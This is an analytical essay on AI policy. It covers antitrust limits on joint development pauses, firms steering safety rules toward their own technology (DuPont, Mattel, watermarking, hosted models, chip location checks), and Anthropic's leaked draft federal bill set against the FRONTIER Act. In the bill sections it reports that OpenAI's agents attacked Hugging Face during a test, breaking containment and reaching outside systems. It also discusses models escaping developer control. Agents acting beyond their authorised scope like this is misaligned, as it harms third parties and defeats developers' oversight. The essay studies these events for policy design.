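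An agreement between AI companies to pause development together could violate American antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but condemn some agreements without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks like one of these. Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

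Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tells the other developers, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies also have little reason to trust each other. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make the pause work, but a court would treat them as proof of an illegal agreement.

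An agreement to pause for safety can be hard to distinguish economically from a cartel. Suppose two leading developers each earn $40 billion a year and each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model. If both release one, neither wins customers from the other. If they agree to wait a year, each postpones $10 billion in spending and loses nothing, while customers get a better product a year later. The agreement is profitable even if the new models are perfectly safe. A company's offer to pause if its rivals do is much weaker evidence of concern about safety than a decision to delay alone, as Anthropic did in the autumn.

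The agreement stops being profitable if a third developer uses the year to catch up. Amodei makes this point in the companies' defence, saying that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the best models and so help challengers. But a law that also held back the challengers would remove their threat to the agreement's profits. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), seems to have had this in mind when he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports.

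### The exemption in Congress

Congress has two main drafts to consider, one that Representative Bob Latta offered as an amendment in June 2026 and one that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) and *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) both protect companies that share information about security risks, such as stolen models, AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. They also protect companies that coordinate delays in training or release. A company that claims the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. The drafts differ in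 how easily the government can intervene.

| | House draft (Latta) | Senate draft (Schiff and Banks) |
|---|---|---|
| **What companies may do about delays** | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate | Coordinate and sign agreements |
| **Who gets notice** | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| **Does the government have to approve?** | No | No |
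| **When the government can get an injunction despite the exemption** | It finds bad faith or unreasonable harm to competition | The companies can't prove their purpose, or the government shows that the delay would probably increase security risks |
| **Can the public read the notice?** | No | No |

The House draft protects better against a cartel because the government can act if a delay unreasonably harms competition. Under the Senate draft, a pause honestly meant to reduce risk would stay protected even if it greatly harmed customers. Neither draft limits how long a delay can last. Since the notices are secret, a competitor or customer might never learn of an agreement it could challenge in court.

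The sponsors describe the Senate draft as narrower than it is. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and says it explicitly prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets. In the draft, that prohibition applies to the clause on sharing information but not the one on delays, though a price-fixing deal would probably still fail the test of purpose. Google and safety groups such as Encode AI support the bill. Encode AI argues that it would remove companies' excuse for staying silent about threats.

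Most antitrust specialists think companies can share technical warnings without a new law. Mondaq notes that federal agencies said in 2014 that exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and the division's current head has invited the labs to bring him their concerns. Most of the unnamed experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

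Guidance would remove less of the legal risk for a joint pause, because it can't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The breadth of the request does justify suspicion, but a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would face the same legal risk and might ask for the same protection.

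A better exemption would require the government to approve each delay, set an end date and publish the terms, with redactions for security. An outside test would trigger the pause, so that the companies couldn't choose a convenient moment. Felstead prefers a law that obliges every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring with each other, so they wouldn't need an exemption. Developers would also lose control over when they pause, so their willingness to accept such a law is a fairly good test of whether they want safety or a cartel.

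## Do companies favour safety methods that suit their own technology?

A company can also profit from a safety rule because it already owns the method the rule requires. Suppose a legislature wants people to be able to recognise AI-generated pictures. It could set a performance standard, such as requiring that a detector catch 95 per cent of them, and let developers decide how to meet it. Or it could require a particular hidden mark. A developer that already used this mark would have little left to do, while its competitors would have to build or license something similar. If the developer sold the mark, it would also gain customers.

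Officials sometimes have good reasons to require a specific method. An inspector can check for a filter much more easily than she can measure everything that leaves a factory's chimney. The method a company has invested in may also be the best one. A rule that suits one company's technology is therefore suspicious mainly when it excludes other methods that would work just as well.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

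DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade, then endorsed international limits in September 1986. A year later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in production by 2000.

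Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the agreement to DuPont's economic interests, together with public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules. CFCs had become a poor business, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. At five times the price, a company could sell only 40 per cent as much and still double its revenue, though its profit would rise by less if the substitute cost more to make. But customers wouldn't pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on government restrictions.

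DuPont said it had simply followed the science when it decided to stop making CFCs altogether. It announced the decision in March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had turned decisively towards substitutes in 1986, so its managers already knew that the company's future depended on them.

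*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, about forty years too early to support the popular claim that DuPont backed the ban because they were running out. DuPont also stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, so it had not spent years planning the ban in order to sell them. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, describes that period as one of denial and delay, and quotes the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975. DuPont seems to have seen a commercial opportunity in substitutes only once it expected regulation anyway.

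Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations had pervasive influence over ozone policy. Later events suggest that DuPont's influence was limited. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning altogether, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

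The public still got the phase-out it needed. Maxwell and Briscoe even advise regulators to look for companies that would profit from a new rule and form coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

### Mattel's laboratories

Mattel, the largest American toy maker, owned testing laboratories. After a series of recalls in 2007 over toys contaminated with lead, six of them by Mattel or its subsidiary Fisher-Price, Congress passed a law in 2008 that required independent laboratories to test products for children aged 12 and under. But the law also accepted "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer owns but must protect from its own influence.

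According to Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009), Mattel pushed hard for the provision that let companies test products in their own laboratories, and its total lobbying spending in 2008 was more than $1 million. The Consumer Product Safety Commission then approved Mattel's laboratories 3–0 and issued no press release. Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* notes that any company with its own laboratory could apply. In practice this excluded small toy makers, which had to pay an outside laboratory for every test.

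Mattel said in its defence that it owned its factories, unlike many competitors, and could do the required tests there. When the commission approved two more Mattel laboratories in 2010, it found that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. That may be right, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2026 that the commission had only recently begun to analyse violations data for manufacturers' own laboratories.

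Mattel's case is simpler than DuPont's because Mattel lobbied for a particular clause and then used it. An AI developer with a large testing team would benefit in the same way from a law that accepted internal tests in place of outside ones.

### Two ways to mark AI-generated content

Content labelling is the best place to look for this behaviour in AI, because several developers own technology for marking AI-generated content. They mostly use statistical watermarks and signed metadata.

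A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token is and then picking one. In a simple watermark, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a list of half the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours tokens on that list. The list changes with every token, so a reader sees nothing odd. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts how many of the text's tokens are on their lists.

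About half the words in human-written text will be on the lists by chance. If the watermark raises this to 60 per cent, a 200-word watermarked passage would contain about 120 listed words instead of 100. Human text reaches 120 about once in 350 passages. A 400-word watermarked passage would contain about 240 instead of 200, a count that human text reaches about once in 25,000 passages. Longer texts are therefore much easier to identify. The watermark also depends on the model having a choice of words, so it works badly for mathematics and short factual answers.

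Editing weakens the watermark by more than the share of words changed. If each list depends on the previous four words, a word carries a reliable signal only if it and those four words are all unchanged. After a quarter of the words are replaced at random, only about 24 per cent of words can still carry a reliable signal.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that shows which tool made the file and how people have edited it. The tool signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the record. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Signed metadata can carry far more information than a watermark, but a screenshot removes it, and plain text has no place to store it.

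*Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's watermark, SynthID, as a family of systems for images, video, audio and text, designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots. No single company owns C2PA, but reading a SynthID mark requires a matching detector. Google opened its detector to users worldwide in October 2026, but it recognises only content marked by Google and its partners, according to *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026).

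A law that required Google's watermark, SynthID, by name would favour Google. But Google has given up some of this advantage. It released the text version as free software in 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images alongside C2PA in May 2026, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026), though no law required it to use Google's watermark.

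### The watermark OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had its own text watermark by 2023 and decided not to use it. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system was 99.9 per cent effective and had been ready for about a year. OpenAI's employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

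OpenAI had commissioned surveys on AI detection and watermarking. One from April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, Willison (2024) notes in *4th August 2024*. But almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI introduced a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*.

OpenAI also gave reasons unrelated to losing users. Someone could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text. The watermark might also stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, a concern quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. False accusations of cheating are a serious problem too. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human writing, a university that checks 100,000 honest essays will have 1,000 of them flagged.

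Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and users didn't notice a difference in quality. This doesn't refute OpenAI's fear of losing users, because OpenAI's users may have worried less about bad writing than about being caught using AI.

OpenAI had a safety method but did not release it, partly because being the only company to use it could have sent customers to competitors. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and a law requiring every developer to watermark its text would largely remove the problem. If companies simply want rules that fit their technology, OpenAI should have campaigned for such a law.

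### What companies said about marking laws

In August 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe backed California's AB 3211, which would have required developers to attach provenance data to AI-generated images, video and audio, and large platforms to show it to users. All three companies belonged to the coalition behind C2PA, so the bill suited a standard they already used. The bill failed without a final vote. That September, California enacted SB 942, which requires developers with more than a million monthly users to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detector. The legislature later postponed the law's start to August 2026. The law doesn't cover text, so it didn't force OpenAI to use its text watermark.

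The EU's AI Act does cover text. Its marking duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in June, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must generally use an invisible watermark, plus signed metadata where the format allows it. Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark. Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, usually for free. By February 2027, they must make watermark detection work across companies' systems.

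The Code names methods but not products. A developer can build its own watermark, license one, or reject the Code and try to prove that something else works equally well. Neutral wording can still favour an established standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reads one passage of the Code as encouraging publishers to put richer information in C2PA records.

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) welcomed the Code in June, said the company had contributed to it, and asked for flexibility given the limits of current techniques. Almost 200 companies had signed by late July, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026). Anthropic also signed. In August, OpenAI was still holding back from watermarking text because of false positives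 and competitive risk.

The companies then complied in different ways. Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark the text of its new models worldwide, as Canakci (2026), in *Anthropic to embed hidden watermarks in Claude AI content*, reports. OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, on 5 October. It switches the watermark on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and lets business customers elsewhere choose it for some models. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports the results of OpenAI's tests:

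| Test | Share of watermarked passages detected |
|---|---|
| **200 tokens, unedited** | About 80% |
| **400 tokens, unedited** | About 95% |
| **400 tokens, separate test, unedited** | About 92% |
| **The same, 10% of words replaced** | 66% |
| **The same, 25% of words replaced** | 17% |

OpenAI watermarks text by default only in the EU, where the law binds its competitors too. It said that starting there gave it room to learn from real use, but a company that feared losing users would likely make the same choice. Anthropic took more commercial risk by also watermarking text in countries where its rivals don't have to.

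OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its text detector at first. This reduces the harm from false accusations, but it also means teachers can't yet use the tool to catch students. Many users in the 2023 survey presumably feared being caught this way. Anthropic hasn't been much more open in practice. Timewell (2026) found that Claude's detector was still in private preview on 6 November.

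OpenAI plans to publish its textGrain watermark for others to use, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. A company that hoped to profit from owning a compulsory watermark would be unlikely to do this.

### Safeguards that depend on hosting

Most leading developers host their best models, meaning they run them on computers they control and sell access. Hosting allows some safeguards that developers of open-weight models can't match after release.

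| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| **Test before release** | Possible | Possible |
| **Check who the users are** | When they open an account or ask for sensitive features | Only at the first download, since anyone can pass on a copy |
| **Monitor how people use it** | Possible | Not on other people's computers |
| **Withdraw it** | Possible within hours | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
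| **Watermark its text** | Applied as the model writes | Users can usually leave it out |

Google's SynthID Text watermark is hard to enforce because it is supplied as a step that adjusts the model's word probabilities while it writes, and whoever runs the model can delete that step. Christ, Gunn and colleagues explain that existing watermarks also depend on keeping the model's parameters secret. They propose building the watermark into the parameters and prove that, under certain conditions, nobody can remove it.

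An early draft of the EU's Code suggested that open-weight developers build marks into their weights in this way, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). This would give them a way to comply. But the technique is much less established than ordinary watermarking, so a rule that relied on it would be harder for them to meet than for companies that host their own models.

Monitoring creates a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office explained to developers how analysing a model's use could form part of their monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic can study their own usage records, but an open-weight developer would have to rely on reports from users and from cloud companies that run its model, if those companies agreed to share them.

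Hosted models do have a safety advantage over open-weight ones. Anthropic was able to halt access to two models when export restrictions required it in June 2026, which an open-weight developer could not have done. But hosting only gives the developer a chance to notice misuse, and a determined attacker can open an account under a false name. Some open-weight users also have good reasons to avoid monitoring. For example, a hospital may want to run a model on its own computers so that patients' records never leave the building.

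A rule that required account checks and monitoring for every model would also give companies that sell hosted access a commercial advantage, because it would push customers towards them. That effect might be worth accepting for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but not for a weak one.

Legislators could reduce the advantage by placing some duties on whoever runs the model. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model can check accounts, keep records and stop serving it, just as OpenAI can. These duties wouldn't reach people who own enough hardware to run the model themselves, so they would work best for models that need a lot of computing power.

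There is little evidence that hosting companies have pursued this advantage through general safety laws. Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though hosting would have made the bill's shutdown requirement easier for them to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have warned about open-weight models, which is not the same as asking for a law that requires hosting.

### Nvidia and the location of its chips

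Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Smugglers can evade the restrictions by shipping chips through another country, so some members of Congress want chips to confirm their location. A chip could do this by answering a signed message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

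Owning the relevant technology is not enough to make a company want a rule. Nvidia is better placed than anyone to build location checks into its chips, but it has not welcomed them. The checks would mostly cost Nvidia money, because they could end sales to buyers who plan to pass chips on and might make honest foreign customers nervous about what else the chips report. In August 2025 the company argued publicly against building kill switches and back doors into chips, which are more intrusive than a location check but raise similar fears.

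Nvidia moved some way towards location checks in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that it announced new compliance measures, which require only some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. By then one of its major customers faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in Congress. Lawmakers were also trying to add parts of the Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks, to the annual defence bill. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to show it could police its own sales before Congress required it to. The company could presumably relax the measures later.

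### How strong is the evidence?

Only Mattel's case comes close to direct proof, because the company lobbied for an exception that it then used. Maxwell and Briscoe show that DuPont's managers understood how a ban would help them, but not that they would have opposed it without that benefit. The evidence on AI is weaker still. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported a bill that suited the C2PA standard, but the standard is open and their competitors can use it too. The claims that Google wants compulsory watermarks because of SynthID, and that closed developers want safety rules in order to make hosting compulsory, are mostly inferred from who would benefit.

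The best-documented commercial motive in AI labelling gave a company a reason not to favour its own technology. OpenAI's surveys and internal debate show that it worried this technology would drive customers away. Whether a company owns a method is therefore a poor predictor of its position on a rule, unless it is also known whether the rule would increase the company's sales. A letter or draft in which a developer asked for its own method and tried to exclude equally good ones would be much stronger evidence of favouritism, but none has come to light.

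## What does Anthropic's draft federal bill show?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Most of the proposals described so far are letters, essays or frameworks, which can leave the hardest choices open, but a bill has to specify who may stop a model, on what evidence and with whose permission. Anthropic also wrote this one for a few congressional offices, not for the public.

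### What the draft would require

The draft puts Anthropic's June framework, which would apply only to the largest developers, into legal language. Developers' main duties, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, would be to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Developers would also have to test their models and run "a robust security program", according to Anthropic's statement in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

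Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department.

Officials would have to do a lot to stop a model:

1. Commerce identifies a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
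2. It shows that the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. It explains in detail why no alternative would prevent the harm.
4. It asks a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and considers how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

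No other federal agency or official could suspend a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that states would lose their own rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would keep their child-safety and civil-rights laws.

### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. It covers the same subjects as Anthropic's draft but gives officials more power. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend a model without asking a judge first, according to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary who would license evaluators and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The under secretary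 would have 180 days to write each set of rules.

| | Anthropic's draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | The largest developers, as in the June framework | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations, with outside assessment for the very large ones |
| **Safety framework** | Required, but Commerce can't set standards for a safe model | Required, with minimum contents set by Commerce |
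| **Evaluators** | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| **Who can stop a model** | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce, by emergency order |
| **Risk that justifies stopping it** | Imminent; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion; three listed causes | Imminent; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| **What the order can stop** | Development, deployment or internal use | Development or deployment |
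| **Containment failures** | Developer reports a model that breaks out and reaches outside systems | Developer reports any loss of control |
| **State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents** | Overridden | New duties overridden |
| **State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk** | Removed | Not specifically removed |

Anthropic's draft and the bill that safety advocates preferred use the same casualty and damage figures, according to PolicyRisk. Mother Jones objected that under Anthropic's draft the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the other bill.

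Anthropic's draft is stronger in some places. Hashim credits it with better provisions on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. FRONTIER also requires developers to report a loss of control, so Anthropic's containment provision may be better mostly because it is more precise. A company could more easily dispute that it had lost control of a model than that the model had entered somebody else's computer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also liked the requirement that auditors work on an ongoing basis and their better access to information.

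The power to halt internal use may be the most important improvement. Developers use new models for their own research before releasing them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. FRONTIER lets Commerce suspend development and deployment, but a company could claim that a finished model used only by its own staff is neither in development nor deployed.

### Would either bill have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

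OpenAI would have had to report the attack under both bills. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is what happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, claimed that the attack "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which seems to be true of blocking but not of reporting.

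Commerce could easily have shown that the danger came from a cyberattack and from agents outside their developer's control. It would have had trouble showing that the harm was large enough to block the model, because, as Baker Botts notes, no incident the leading labs have disclosed was on that scale.

However, the test concerns future harm. Suppose officials had estimated a 5 per cent chance that the same agents would next attack a hospital network and kill 200 people. The expected toll would be ten deaths, which is enough reason to switch the agents off. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide whether a 5 per cent chance counts as a "foreseeable, imminent risk", and would not have to defer to the officials' estimate. Under FRONTIER, Commerce would decide that itself and could act the same day.

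Neither bill would have interrupted the attack, because OpenAI allegedly learned of it only days later. The power to block would have mattered afterwards, if OpenAI had wanted to keep running the model before it understood what had gone wrong.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Bullock gave Anthropic credit for going further than other frontier developers, but most of the other reactions were much harsher. Cimino replied within days.

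**Evaluators.** Bullock mainly objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. He expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest, least bothersome audits, roughly as happened when Indian factories chose and paid their own auditors. Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that the evaluator may also be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator would therefore also weaken the government's power to block a model. Cimino largely conceded the point and said Anthropic was working on requirements for evaluators and ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

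Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft bill requires a judge to consider what an order would cost the developer, but not what would happen without the order. This overstates the problem a little, since the Commerce Department would already have had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before the judge weighed those costs. But a judge required by law to consider one side's losses may still give them too much weight.

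Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure with urgent action on workplace hazards. Mowshowitz answered that American workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He also thought the comparison was poor because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to suspend a model first and argue afterwards.

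Recent events support both men. If a model is about to cause a catastrophe, even a few days of litigation could be too long. But according to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration gave no public explanation for the export controls that halted two Anthropic models in June. A law could guard against both dangers with an order that takes effect immediately and expires after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

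Cimino said Anthropic had copied its thresholds from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. California's SB 53 uses them to help define which risks a developer must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft also uses them to determine when the government may intervene, and thresholds that are reasonable for risk reporting may be too high for deciding when to act in an emergency.

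Calvin was angriest about a clause that seemed to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. According to thezvi, eight states that were suing OpenAI had asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the clause correctly, it would prevent state courts from granting such a request on catastrophic-risk grounds. He concluded that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does.

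Cimino defended federal standards for disclosure and incident reports but admitted that the wording was "not precise enough". He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. His reply did not resolve Calvin's main objection, because requiring a company to be able to shut down its model is different from having the power to order the shutdown.

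**Anthropic's own standard.** Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, pointed out that Anthropic's June framework opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as rigorous as its own. Khan notes that the framework would have let the government block or even reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The October draft would allow this only if a catastrophe were imminent and a judge agreed. The draft therefore seems to fail the company's own standard for overriding state law, a criticism that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

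Hashim objected that the bill was too rigid because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI audits, told him a law that overrides so many state rules should at least be able to evolve. Cimino said Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry, but offered no legislative text.

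Mowshowitz thought it was strange for a safety-minded company to open negotiations with a weaker bill than FRONTIER, which was already in Congress. The House sponsors had agreed on FRONTIER before the Hugging Face attack became public, and he expected the November elections to make stronger laws possible. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Their newness may explain why the draft doesn't limit the pace of AI development, but it is a poor explanation for the missing licences, since FRONTIER already included them.

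### Two revisions in November

On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision turns that clause into a federal minimum that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective, which could be hard to judge if, for example, the law required faster incident reports but weaker audits. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

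Eleven days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
- **Compulsory tests and audits** by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
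- **Embedded evaluators** with access similar to an employee's, as in bank supervision.
- **A waiting period** of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend it.
- **Capability thresholds**, set by a qualified agency, above which a model can't go ahead without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei added that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These principles address several of the October criticisms, at least on paper.

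| Criticism of the October draft | Answer in Amodei's principles |
|---|---|
| **Evaluators need no licence** | Outside testers need one |
| **Developers can shop for lenient evaluators** | Partly answered, by embedded evaluators |
| **Only an imminent catastrophe justifies blocking** | An "unacceptable" risk is enough |
| **States lose their laws** | States may go further "in most areas" |
| **Nobody can update the rules** | An agency sets thresholds and can extend the wait |
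| **50 casualties or $1 billion is too high** | No new figure |

The answers still depend on wording that hasn't been written yet. A hostile lawyer could define "unacceptable" risk almost as narrowly as "imminent" catastrophe, and "most areas" could leave out the power to suspend a model. Embedded evaluators could still be lenient if the company chose them, and Mowshowitz says developers aren't giving current ones all the access they promised. He is also sceptical of written risk assessments, because Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

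Others thought even a faithful law would be inadequate. In Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Approving models one at a time could therefore give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carried on as before. That objection also applies to FRONTIER and any other law that relies on testing.

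### Sixty days for everyone, fourteen for Anthropic

Anthropic plans to try a waiting period itself. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Infocom notes that this is shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of that wait.

Suppose a developer could build a successor in 120 days if it used its newest model from the first day. If it had to wait to use that model and could do no other work in the meantime, a 14-day wait would lengthen development by 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real delay would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with older models. But a company that waited 90 days alone might still lose its lead, while a law would also delay its competitors.

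The shorter trial is therefore consistent with either a sincere wish for a law or a company that finds it easy to recommend a long wait while no bill contains one. The trial would be more informative if Anthropic published how much work it postponed. If its staff normally spend two weeks checking a new model before using it for research, a 14-day wait would not delay that research. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, so it could also end the trial if the wait became burdensome.

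### Why did Anthropic write it this way?

Commercial interest explains much of the October draft. Self-certified evaluators, weaker state powers and rules that only Congress can tighten would make regulation more predictable for any large developer. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though this shows only that Congress had become more important to the company. Commercial interest is a poorer explanation for the power to halt internal use, which could interrupt Anthropic's own research at a critical time.

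Fear of arbitrary government action explains the court procedure better. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls. Bullock said the main provisions that Anthropic weakened, FRONTIER's broad rulemaking and emergency powers, were also the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he disliked. The journalist Kelsey Piper reluctantly concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will.

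But fear of the president doesn't explain why Anthropic would take power away from state courts, which he doesn't control. The draft also might not have protected the company from a repeat of June, when the government used export controls, because Cimino said it left those in place. He may have been describing the draft too generously, since it forbids every other agency and official to suspend a model. If he was right, the draft restricted a power the government didn't have yet but not the export controls it had already used.

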